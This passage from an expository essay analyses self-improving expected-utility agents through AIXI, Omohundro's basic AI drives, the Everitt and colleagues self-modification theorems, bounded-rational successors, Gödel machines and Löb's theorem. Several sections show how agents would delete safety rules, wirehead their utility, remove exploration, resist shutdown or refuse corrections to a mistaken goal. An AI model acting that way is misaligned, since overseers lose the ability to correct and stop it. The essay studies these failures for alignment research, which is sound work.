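# Specifying probabilities, outcomes and utilities for expected-utility agents that self-improve

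## What an expected-utility agent has to be given

An expected-utility agent chooses among actions by taking averages. For each action it lists what might happen, multiplies the probability of each outcome by a number for how good that outcome is, adds up the products, and then takes the action with the highest total. The number is the outcome's utility, and the total is the action's expected utility. Economists use the idea as a model of how people decide. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to define what an ideal agent would do, and now and then to build one. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

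EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all o,

where P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. The general theory puts utility in place of money, because people care about other things too, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of objective chances, because usually nobody knows the chances.

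Before the agent can do this arithmetic, someone has to supply the probabilities, the list of outcomes and the utilities. The probabilities and utilities reflect a familiar division between fact and value. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of language models, describes expected utility as combining a descriptive part, the world model (the agent's account of how actions lead to outcomes), with an evaluative part, the utility function. The list of outcomes is easier to overlook because both parts rely on it. An agent can't assign a probability or a utility to something it can't represent. Good values do not make up for a fault in the probabilities or the list of outcomes. In an example from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a drone has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

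Faults in these inputs matter more in an agent that can improve itself, because it uses the inputs to decide which improvements to make. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. One is recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research and may come to improve their own capabilities.

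### A robot, a bridge and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot has to get across a river. It can take an old bridge, which is quick but may collapse, or a detour, which is safe and slow. Its designers value a fast delivery at 1, a late one at 0.9 and the loss of the robot at 0. The bridge holds with probability 0.8. The detour then wins by 0.9 to 0.8, and a robot with the right inputs takes it. A single wrong input is enough to send the robot onto the bridge:

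| The robot's inputs | Expected utility of bridge | Expected utility of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the designers intend | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0.90 | Detour |
| Believes the bridge holds with probability 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 | 0.90 | Bridge |
| Records "lost" as merely "late" | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 | 0.90 | Bridge |
| Values "late" at 0.7 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0.70 | Bridge |

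By the designers' numbers, all three faulty robots do equally badly. Each gives up 0.1 of expected utility and has a one-in-five chance of ending up in the river. The robots' own estimates barely reflect this. The robot that cannot tell "lost" from "late" has the most optimistic estimate, because its list of outcomes includes nothing worse than a delay.

An error also has to be large enough to change the robot's choice. As long as "lost" has utility 0, the bridge beats the detour exactly when the probability that it holds exceeds the utility of "late". A robot that wrongly sets that probability at 0.88 still takes the detour, and so does one that wrongly sets the utility of "late" at 0.82, so testing them only on this river would not reveal either error.

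Someone who sees a robot drive onto the bridge cannot tell which input is wrong, and each fault needs a different repair. A structural survey of the bridge would correct the overconfident robot but not the other two. More observations help if the observer can hold one of the inputs fixed. Suppose the observer tells each robot the chance p that the bridge will hold today, and each robot accepts the figure. The formerly overconfident robot then switches to the bridge at p = 0.9, as it should, and the robot that undervalues lateness switches at 0.7. The robot with the short list of outcomes expects 0.9 + 0.1p from the bridge, so it crosses at any p above 0. But a robot that has "lost" on its list and values it at 0.9 would behave the same way, so the observer cannot distinguish these two however many crossings they watch.

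Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that turns such switching points into a general method. If the observer knows the agent's utility function, and the agent responds well to a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings, its choices determine its causal model of whatever affects its utility. The method fails without the utility function, because many combinations of goal and world model produce the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) find in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists face the same obstacle when they infer people's preferences from behaviour, because several reward functions explain the same choices.

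The problem is harder if the agent may also be bad at planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that we know a person's complete policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, and ask which reward function lies behind it. They prove that any reward function fits the policy, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns rewards into actions. For example, a perfect planner with a certain goal acts exactly like a planner that does as badly as it can at the opposite goal. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, since they argue that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that no observation could supply. An engineer who wrote the robot's utility function by hand can read it directly, but this is less useful for systems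 that learn their world models in training, as Levine notes present AI agents do.

### Acting over time

The robot at the river makes one choice. An agent that acts repeatedly accumulates a history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far, and its policy gives an action for every history it might have. It then needs a way to compare good things that arrive at different times. The usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies each later step's utility once more, so that a policy is worth the expected value of

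u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

A payoff a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but less than 0.01 per cent as much when γ is 0.9.

The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule as its history grows. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot's figure of 0.8 comes from two hypotheses: the bridge is sound (probability 2/3) and holds with probability 0.95, or it is weak (probability 1/3) and holds with probability 0.5. The robot watches a van of its own weight cross safely. The probability that the bridge is sound rises from 0.67 to 0.79, and the probability that it holds next time rises from 0.80 to 0.86. After three safe crossings, that second probability is 0.92, and the robot,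 with the same utilities, now rightly prefers the bridge.

The robot is right to do so only if one of its two hypotheses is true. If the bridge holds in dry weather but gives way in wet weather, the robot will still cross in the rain with 92 per cent confidence after three sunny crossings. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among the hypotheses they consider. An agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, therefore determines what it can learn.

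One answer is to use the universal prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) writes the weight of a program q as 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its probability. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined, combines this prior with the discounted sum above. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the prior, and learns by eliminating programs that no longer agree with its history (*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2012). No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as an upper limit because no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under that prior.

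AIXI still has to be given its reward from outside, although *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls it complete, in contrast to theories that leave the choice of prior open. Genewein and colleagues add that someone must pick a discounting scheme, because no way of weighing near rewards against distant ones is uniquely optimal, and that the universal prior depends on the machine language used to measure program length. They also describe a difficulty for self-improvement. AIXI is not computable, so it falls outside its own class of hypotheses and cannot consider itself part of the world it acts on, though an extension from 2025 addresses this. Hibbard writes an agent in general as Π(ρ, u, w, A, O), with separate places to fill in for the prior, the utility function, the discounting scheme, the possible actions and the possible observations.

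### What self-improvement can change

An agent that improves itself might gain computing power, a better world model, new actions, or access to its own code. These changes mostly help an agent that has the right inputs. Each can also make a previously harmless error harmful.

More computing power can expose an error in an agent's utilities. A robot that wrongly assigns "late" a utility of 0.7 behaves perfectly as long as its planner is too slow to look beyond the marked roads and consider the bridge. A faster planner finds the bridge, which is the only place where the error matters.

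A better world model can do the same damage by correcting a mistake. Suppose the robot values "late" at 0.7 and wrongly believes that the bridge holds with probability 0.6. It takes the detour, as its designers want, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Then it learns that the true probability is 0.8 and drives onto the bridge, because its mistake about the bridge no longer offsets the error in its utility function. A new world model may also describe the world in different terms from those the utility function uses. Hibbard proposes that designers of agents for the physical world specify what they care about, such as a particular person, with descriptions and images that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. He accepts that the specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

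New actions can have effects that the list of outcomes leaves out. With bigger wheels, the robot can ford the river and cut across a farmer's seedlings. Its list covers only when the parcel arrives and whether the robot survives, which was enough while it could only use roads. The list omits crop damage, so a trip that flattens the seedlings still counts as "fast" and gets the full utility of 1.

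If the robot can edit its own code, it can remove a safeguard that limits the effects of an error. Suppose the designers, unsure of their numbers, add a rule that forbids bridges. The robot that values "late" at 0.7 obeys because the rule is part of its program. Once it can edit that program, it uses its current inputs to calculate an expected utility of 0.7 with the rule and 0.8 without it, so it deletes the rule. It has no such reason to change the wrong utility. Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions.

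Not every kind of error grows with capability, though. Errors in probabilities tend to shrink as evidence comes in, provided that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and the agent explores enough to find that evidence. Levine reports a related theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel: the longer the chain of sub-goals an agent can achieve, the more accurate the world model its policy must contain. No such result covers utilities. Nothing the robot sees on the bridge is evidence about whether lateness should count for 0.9 or 0.7, unless its designers have made the utility function itself something to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann expect failures from badly specified rewards to become "more frequent and grave" as systems outperform people, act too fast for constant oversight and take on more complex tasks.

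### Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

So far the robot has maximised expected utility because its designers built it to. According to a well-known argument, sufficiently capable agents will end up behaving this way whoever builds them. Bales traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of AI.

The argument rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent chooses between gambles as if it were maximising the expectation of a utility function, provided its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C (continuity). Mixing a third gamble into two others,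 in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers (independence).

An agent that violates one of the conditions can supposedly be led into a sure loss. For example, an agent might prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. Starting with an apple, it pays a penny to swap for a banana, another for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. It has lost three pence and can repeat the cycle. According to this argument, capable agents will not accept such losses, so they will meet the conditions and therefore act as expected-utility maximisers.

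Bales rejects the argument at every step. He points out that no one has found a sure loss for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one per cent risk of something terrible, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in ten thousand, or any smaller risk. These payments may be unwise, but each one makes the agent a little safer.

He also doubts that capable agents would bother to become immune. A cyclic preference does no harm until someone knows of it, wants to profit from it and has the fruit to trade, and anyone who wants to cheat the agent can lie to it instead. Becoming immune also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable in a detailed enough model of the world. Company boards survive in fiercely competitive markets without immunity, even though majority voting can give them cyclic preferences.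 This happens if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. An agent that designs its own successor has another reason not to remove its cycles. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle might pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent would see as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales's account still supports a weaker claim, that competition and training push agents towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations they often meet or in which someone is likely to exploit them. That seems fair, and evidence from language models so far fits it loosely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains and predicted further choices with a mean accuracy of 94 per cent, but also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.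 *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that its models largely satisfied the axioms it tested, with two exceptions. Adding an option could change the models' preference between the existing ones, and the models were biased towards certain positions in a list of near-identical options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models twelve sets of moral choices each. A single ranking of principles could account for 36 of the 60 results, but not for all twelve from any one model.

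The argument depends on coherence growing with capability, which is disputed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) challenges the claim in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have more coherent preferences. In tests that varied the intensity of the main consideration in each choice, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent.

Bales's last and most serious objection is that even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, knowing this doesn't let us predict what they will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The fruit trader may value a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case it got what it wanted at each step for a penny. Predicting behaviour from the theory requires assumptions about which utilities and probabilities the agent is likely to have.

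Agents that all maximise expected utility can behave very differently depending on what their utility functions range over. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by whether they assign utility to states of the environment, to their own internal states, to their observations or to their actions. A program that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe has utilities over environmental states, and is the standard example of a maximiser that would take over everything it could. The same paper's "twitch-bot" assigns utility only to the act of twitching, so it twitches and has no use for resources. An agent with utilities over its observations might settle for a convincing virtual reality. Utilities can also range over whole histories, which lets them express something like keeping a promise, which depends on what the agent did earlier.

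The robot's designers could use this freedom to assign 1 to taking the detour and 0 to every other act. The robot would then stay off the bridge regardless of what it believed about the timbers or how fast its planner became. But the designers would have made the decision themselves, so they would have to foresee every day on which the detour is the wrong road. Otherwise the robot would, for example, drive into the water when the detour floods.

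## A chess program that can rewrite its own utility function

A delivery robot that can edit its own code has a reason to delete the rule that keeps it off bridges, but no reason to correct the utility function that sends it onto them. Omohundro makes the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he claims that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A change to the utility function alters every later choice, and the agent has to judge that change using its old function. A later version with a different goal will usually achieve less of what the old function counts as good, so the change scores badly. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that if your goal is to play good chess, you should resist a new goal that would mean playing less of it.

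The new goal may be harmless. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines someone trying to make a chess robot play checkers as well. If the robot spent half its time on checkers, its present utility function, which counts only chess, would rate the change about half as high as staying the same. In a more drastic case from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, and the agent then works against everything it used to pursue.

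Omohundro thinks the same reasoning gives an agent reason to work out exactly what its goals are. Its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, and the agent can expect its later versions to modify themselves again. Those modifications will serve its present goals only if it has made them explicit. He doubts that designers could prevent this by blocking self-modification. An agent without access to its own machine code could, for instance, build a second program to do the computations it cannot do itself.

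He allows some exceptions, which arise because a utility function is also physically stored in the machine. An agent whose utility function rewards it for every moment at which the stored function has the value zero does best by overwriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself utility for retaliating no matter what it loses and show the new function to its rivals, who then have a reason to leave it alone. A destitute agent might let a marketer pay it to care about the marketer's products.

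*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the argument itself. It claims that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to its goals, because after giving the goal up, it no longer has it. This objection seems weak against an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent uses its old utility function to compare changing that function with its other possible actions. If the change scores worse than some alternative, choosing it is already a failure to maximise. The objection is stronger against agents that drift into new goals without choosing to, or that are rational only in some weaker sense.

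### Three ways to score the same change

Omohundro assumes that an agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how modifying itself will change its behaviour. Whether an agent does both depends on how its designers wrote its expected-utility calculation. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of writing this calculation and finds that two go wrong.

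In the model, each action has two parts. One acts on the world, as a chess move does, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action or, in a variant of the model, the utility function that will guide it. An agent that selects the policy or utility function it already has does not change. A utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up these numbers with a discount factor γ, so no future can have a total utility above 1/(1 − γ). The agent can make any change to itself at any step. Real systems have far fewer options, but a proof that an agent with every option will not harm itself also covers agents with fewer options.

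Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a policy already specifies an action for every history. A program that changes its opening after losing ten games may still be following the policy it started with.

Everitt and colleagues' example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function equals that reward. A bug in the interface lets the program type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

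To compare how the three calculations treat the bug, suppose γ is 0.9, so the best possible future is worth 10. Suppose also that honest play earns an average reward of 0.6 a step, so it is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With a utility function that always returns 1, the altered program rates all moves equally, so suppose it plays carelessly and earns a reward of only 0.1 a step.

In the table, h is the history including the current step, uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ are the utility function and policy that its action selects. π is the policy the agent is evaluating, and V(h, π) is the value of continuing from h if π chooses the next action. The agent averages each expression over what it might observe.

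| Agent | Value of an action | Honest play | Setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h, π) | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | uₜ(h) + γV(h, π) | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | uₜ(h) + γV(h, πₜ₊₁) | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. If it uses the bug, every step scores 1, and the total is 10.

The ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout the calculation, but it also assumes that its current policy will keep choosing the moves. It therefore predicts the same games, worth 6, whether or not it enters the command.

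The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the moves that the altered program would make. It calculates that the alteration would yield 0.6 from the current move and 0.1 from each later step, a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it leaves the bug alone.

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Whatever has happened so far, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that sets the utility function to a constant 1 at every step. Such a policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy could collect. Better foresight does not help, because even if the agent correctly predicted its own careless chess, it would score that chess with the new function, which returns 1 for everything.

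After the change, the chess rewards no longer affect what the program does. In the worst scenario Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent's only goal is to survive and keep receiving high utility, and people might find it hard to stop. They also consider milder outcomes, in which the agent is indifferent to being shut down, and leave open what determines which outcome occurs. They warn that agents designed to optimise the utility of each step as it arrives, as in reinforcement learning, have this incentive to modify themselves.

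Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It predicts that its present policy will choose all later moves. If two policies make the same moves in the world and differ only in one self-modification, it therefore expects the same future from both and values them equally. In the chess example it has a tie at 6 and may break the tie the wrong way. It could then damage itself by accident, much as a Mars rover might run into a rock and break its own computer. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers treated the agent as separate from the world and so assumed that no action could affect the agent itself.

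By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, as measured by the initial utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would play badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this one bad response makes the new policy's expected value strictly lower than that of keeping the initial policy, and an agent that chooses optimally rejects it. The policy it does adopt is therefore optimal at the next step, where the same argument applies again.

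The theorem allows some self-modification. A realistic chess program would accept a faster version of its search routine, or a new utility function that led to exactly the same moves. The guarantee covers only the histories that the program's own actions lead to, so a later policy may choose terrible moves in positions that the program would never enter. Those moves do harm only if something else puts the program in such a position.

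Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier. In Proposition 4 of Hibbard's paper, a policy π takes a history h and returns both an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next. The value of the policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′),

averaged over what the agent might observe after a′. Hibbard's agent picks the action and next policy with the highest value, and it keeps its present policy if that is among the best. Suppose it nevertheless switches. Then the new policy must be strictly better, which means that it does strictly better after at least one observation. But the agent's present policy already picks the best available action and successor after every observation, so nothing can beat it there.

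This proof depends heavily on the rule about ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. With Hibbard's rule, the ignorant chess program would leave the bug alone because it expects no gain from it. Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent never adopts a policy that plays worse, however it breaks ties.

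Hibbard explains that an agent can still improve its predictions under Proposition 4. It cannot look ahead with its present model and see that another model would predict better, but it can find this out by looking back at its history. This kind of learning is already part of how the agent works. In contrast, the agent judges any replacement for its utility function by looking ahead with the function it has.

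### What the guarantee leaves out

All three theorems assume modification-independence, which means that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe depend on what it does in the world, not directly on how it has modified itself. The chess program satisfies this assumption because the interface responds to a move in the same way whatever utility function led to it. The assumption would fail if an opponent could read the program's code and choose an opening based on it.

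The formal result is consistent with Omohundro's exceptions because it applies to a setting in which they cannot arise. A utility function that refers to its own stored value depends directly on self-modification. Deleting part of the function frees memory that the agent can use. A commitment to retaliate works only because rivals can see it, and agents that can inspect one another's code are outside the result's setting.

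Everitt and colleagues prefer not to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, because some modifications are useful, such as one that makes the program faster without changing its play. Designers would find it hard to exempt only the useful ones. Theorem 16 shows that the penalty is unnecessary, provided the agent knows what each modification would do. That is a strong condition, especially if the modified version can reason in ways the present one cannot follow.

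The theorem also applies only to changes to the utility function. A realistic program that keeps "the reward I receive" as its utility function might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it send high rewards for lost games.

A more serious problem is that the agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a correct one. Suppose the designers wanted a program that gives beginners interesting games, but gave it a utility function that counts wins. By the utility they intended, its present play scores only 0.2 a step, and a corrected utility function would raise this to 0.8. The designers would value the correction at 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 and leaving the program alone at 2. But the corrected program would win less often, scoring only 0.3 a step by the present function, compared with 0.6 now. The program therefore values the correction at 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3 and staying as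 it is at 6, so it resists the correction.

Under Theorem 16, this resistance is a success because the theorem measures performance by the initial utility function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that lead an agent to accept such updates. Everitt and colleagues also mention a related difficulty for designers who want an agent to revise its utility function as it learns what people value. If learning replaces the function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

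The program may also remove its own exploration for the same reason. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions occasionally, in case its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the chess program plays a random move one time in twenty and earns 0.2 instead of 0.6 when it does. Its average falls to 0.58 a step, worth 5.8, and deleting the random moves would bring the value back to 6. Those moves might have uncovered a much better opening, but the program counts that benefit only to the extent that its current model predicts it. If the model wrongly rules the opening out, the program's calculation includes no loss from deleting the random moves.

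Here self-modification makes an error in the agent's probabilities harder to correct, because the agent has removed its means of getting the evidence. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar conflict in self-modifying learners, where edits that improve immediate or expected performance can damage the conditions for later learning. That damage may also make corrections from people less effective.

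### Programs that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always finds the best action, which no real chess program does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model of self-modification and ask how much an agent with small errors could lose. They measure the loss from a given step onwards, without discounting it for the time that has already passed. They define the errors as follows, each with a size ε:

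- An agent has a choice error of ε if the expected discounted utility of what it chooses is at most ε below the best it could achieve.
- It has a utility error of ε if ε is the largest difference, over all histories, between the utility it gives a single step and the correct utility.
- It has a belief error of ε if, after any history and action, its probability for any set of next observations is within ε of the correct probability.

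The sizes of these errors are not directly comparable, because a choice error of 0.01 is a loss over the agent's whole discounted future, while a utility or belief error of 0.01 can recur at every step.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, a utility error can reduce the program's total utility by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. The factor of 2 appears because the program may overrate a bad action by 0.01 and underrate a good one by 0.01. For example, if one way of playing yields a utility of 1 per step and another yields 0.98, the program may value both at 0.99. It may then choose the worse one every time and lose 0.02 per step.

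A belief error of the same size can lose the agent at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is about 1.65. The loss is larger because errors about single steps add up when the agent predicts many steps ahead. After ten steps, a predicted probability may be off by almost 0.1. In a chess version of the case that Tětek and colleagues use to test the bound, the program earns 1 a step until it crashes, and nothing afterwards. One way of playing never crashes it, and another crashes it with probability 0.02 a step, but the program believes that the risk is 0.01 either way. It may therefore always play the risky way, which loses it about 1.5.

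Neither limit grows as the program keeps modifying itself. The limit for a choice error does. It is ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ):

| Step | Most the agent can expect to lose from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t−1). By step 67 this factor is below 0.001, so even losing the whole remaining future, worth 10, counts for less than 0.01 at the start. A program with a choice error of 0.01 may therefore hand over to a series of successors that play perfectly for 66 steps and as badly as possible from step 67 on. Tětek and colleagues construct such a series to show that the worst possible loss comes close to the limit.

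An agent with a utility or belief error still chooses perfectly by its own utilities and probabilities. Theorem 16 applies to it on those terms, so it never adopts a successor that it considers worse. Its judgement is slightly wrong, but no more so at step 67 than at step 1. An agent with a choice error can accept a successor that is slightly worse even by the agent's own calculation, and the successor's mistakes can be large by the time they happen.

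How self-modifying agents differ from agents that cannot modify themselves depends on how we describe the latter. A fixed policy could also include an instruction to lose every game from step 67. Tětek and colleagues' comparison makes sense if an agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best choice at every step, so that it would recognize at step 67 that losing is a bad plan. A self-modifying agent may by then have replaced the procedure it would have used to recognize this.

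Whether the loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If the designers really care less than a thousandth as much about step 67 as about step 1, they have lost at most 0.01, which is negligible to them. Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that designers care about the long run and use a discount factor because planning far ahead is computationally too hard.

Raising the discount factor slows the deterioration. At 0.99, a choice error of 0.01 takes about 917 steps to reach the maximum loss, which is now 100. But a longer horizon also gives mistaken predictions more time to add up, and the limit for a belief error of 0.01 rises from 1.65 out of 10 to 99.5 out of 100. A discount factor that is too low can also cause large losses. An agent with γ at 0.9 gives the first seven steps more weight than all later steps together, so it may sacrifice everything afterwards for a good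 start. If the correct factor is 0.99, Tětek and colleagues' formula puts the worst loss at about 87 out of 100. This loss does not grow with time either, but it is large from the start.

### How to read a worst-case bound

These are limits on how badly an agent with a given error could do, and Tětek and colleagues say they do not predict that agents will do so badly. A program that planned to deliberately lose every game from step 67 would be very unusual, because its errors would all have to point in the same direction and occur only after discounting had made their effect on utility small. Real errors might partly cancel out.

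The paper also considers random errors in utilities and beliefs. In a simple example, a random utility error of 0.01 leads to an expected loss of 0.05, a quarter of the worst-case loss. The paper has no such result for choice errors, the only kind that compounds, so it doesn't show how fast a typical agent would deteriorate, or whether it would. It also leaves open whether an agent that knew about its own choice errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

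A small bound on choice errors can also hide a disaster in a rare case, because the bound is an average over what the agent might observe. For example, a program might play perfectly except after one observation with probability 0.001. If it then loses everything from the next step on, which is worth 9, its expected loss is only 0.009, within the permitted 0.01.

The limit of 0.2 for a utility error holds only if the utility function is within 0.01 of the correct one for every possible history, including kinds the designers never thought of. A function that is right almost everywhere but wrong by 0.5 about one kind of outcome has an error of 0.5 by this definition. The limit is then 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10, which is everything the agent could lose, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Omitting an outcome from the list can easily produce an error of that size, as when the delivery robot gives full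 utility to a trip that flattens a farmer's seedlings.

Tětek and colleagues also assume that no operator can correct the agent's goals, beliefs or behaviour, and they take their result as a reason to work on making such correction possible. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends rechecking guarantees whenever a system revises the procedure that selects its successors. In the chess example, a check at step 67 that compared the program's play with the best available would show the whole loss of 10, while a check at step 1 that used the program's own discounted total would show a loss of less than 0.01.

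## An agent that must rely on its own successor

The realistic chess program rejects harmful changes to itself because it can predict how each altered version would play. It cannot do this for a successor that plays much better than it does. If it could predict every move of a stronger player, it could make those moves itself and would already be as strong. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) therefore want any theory of trust between agents to respect the Vingean Principle, which allows for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

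The program has to judge such a successor by general facts, like its goal and how it reaches its conclusions. If the successor uses the program's own methods, only faster, the program can trust it only if it trusts those methods. That trust is surprisingly hard to arrange for an agent that demands proof.

### Rewriting code only after a proof

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a design for a program that must prove a change to its own code is useful before making it. According to Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), its initial software includes axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, a utility function chosen by the user, and whatever the designers know about the environment, including probabilities. The software also includes a proof searcher, which systematically generates pairs of a program and a proof. The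 machine runs a program if the paired proof shows that running it would rewrite the machine's code in a way that raises utility. The rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The machine makes a rewrite only if it can prove that changing now is better than continuing to search, not just better than keeping its present code. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. Suppose the present code will earn 6 and a rewrite the machine has just found would earn 7. If the axioms imply that another hour of searching has an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 9, and that the machine could otherwise still make the one worth 7, then continuing to search is worth 8, minus any utility lost by spending the hour.

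A Gödel machine's optimality is relative to its axioms and utility function. If one controlled the delivery robot and had an axiom that the bridge holds with probability 0.95, it could prove that the bridge was the better route and then prove the value of a rewrite that got it to the bridge sooner. A faulty utility function would do similar damage. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which studies limits on verifying self-modifications, shows that the gap between a proxy and the real objective can lower an agent's true score even if the agent never modifies its goals.

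Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. That seems right only for humans who insist on a proof from the same axioms. A programmer who tries a faster search routine on a thousand chess positions may reasonably adopt it without proof.

A deeper difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will also act on proofs. To show that the rewrite is useful, the present machine may need to show that whatever its successor proves will be true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits when it can do this.

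### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic and can use it to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can also prove X. A system can therefore prove that its proofs of X are reliable only if it can already prove X. For example, a consistent system cannot prove that 1 = 2, so it also cannot prove that if it did prove 1 = 2, then 1 would equal 2.

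The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that means "if the system proves L, then X". Assume that the system can prove "if the system proves X, then X".

1. If the system proved L, it could check that proof and so prove that it had proved L. Together with L, this gives X. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if the system proves L, then it proves X".
2. Combined with the assumption, this gives "if the system proves L, then X".
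3. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
4. From L and the fact that it has proved L, the system derives X.

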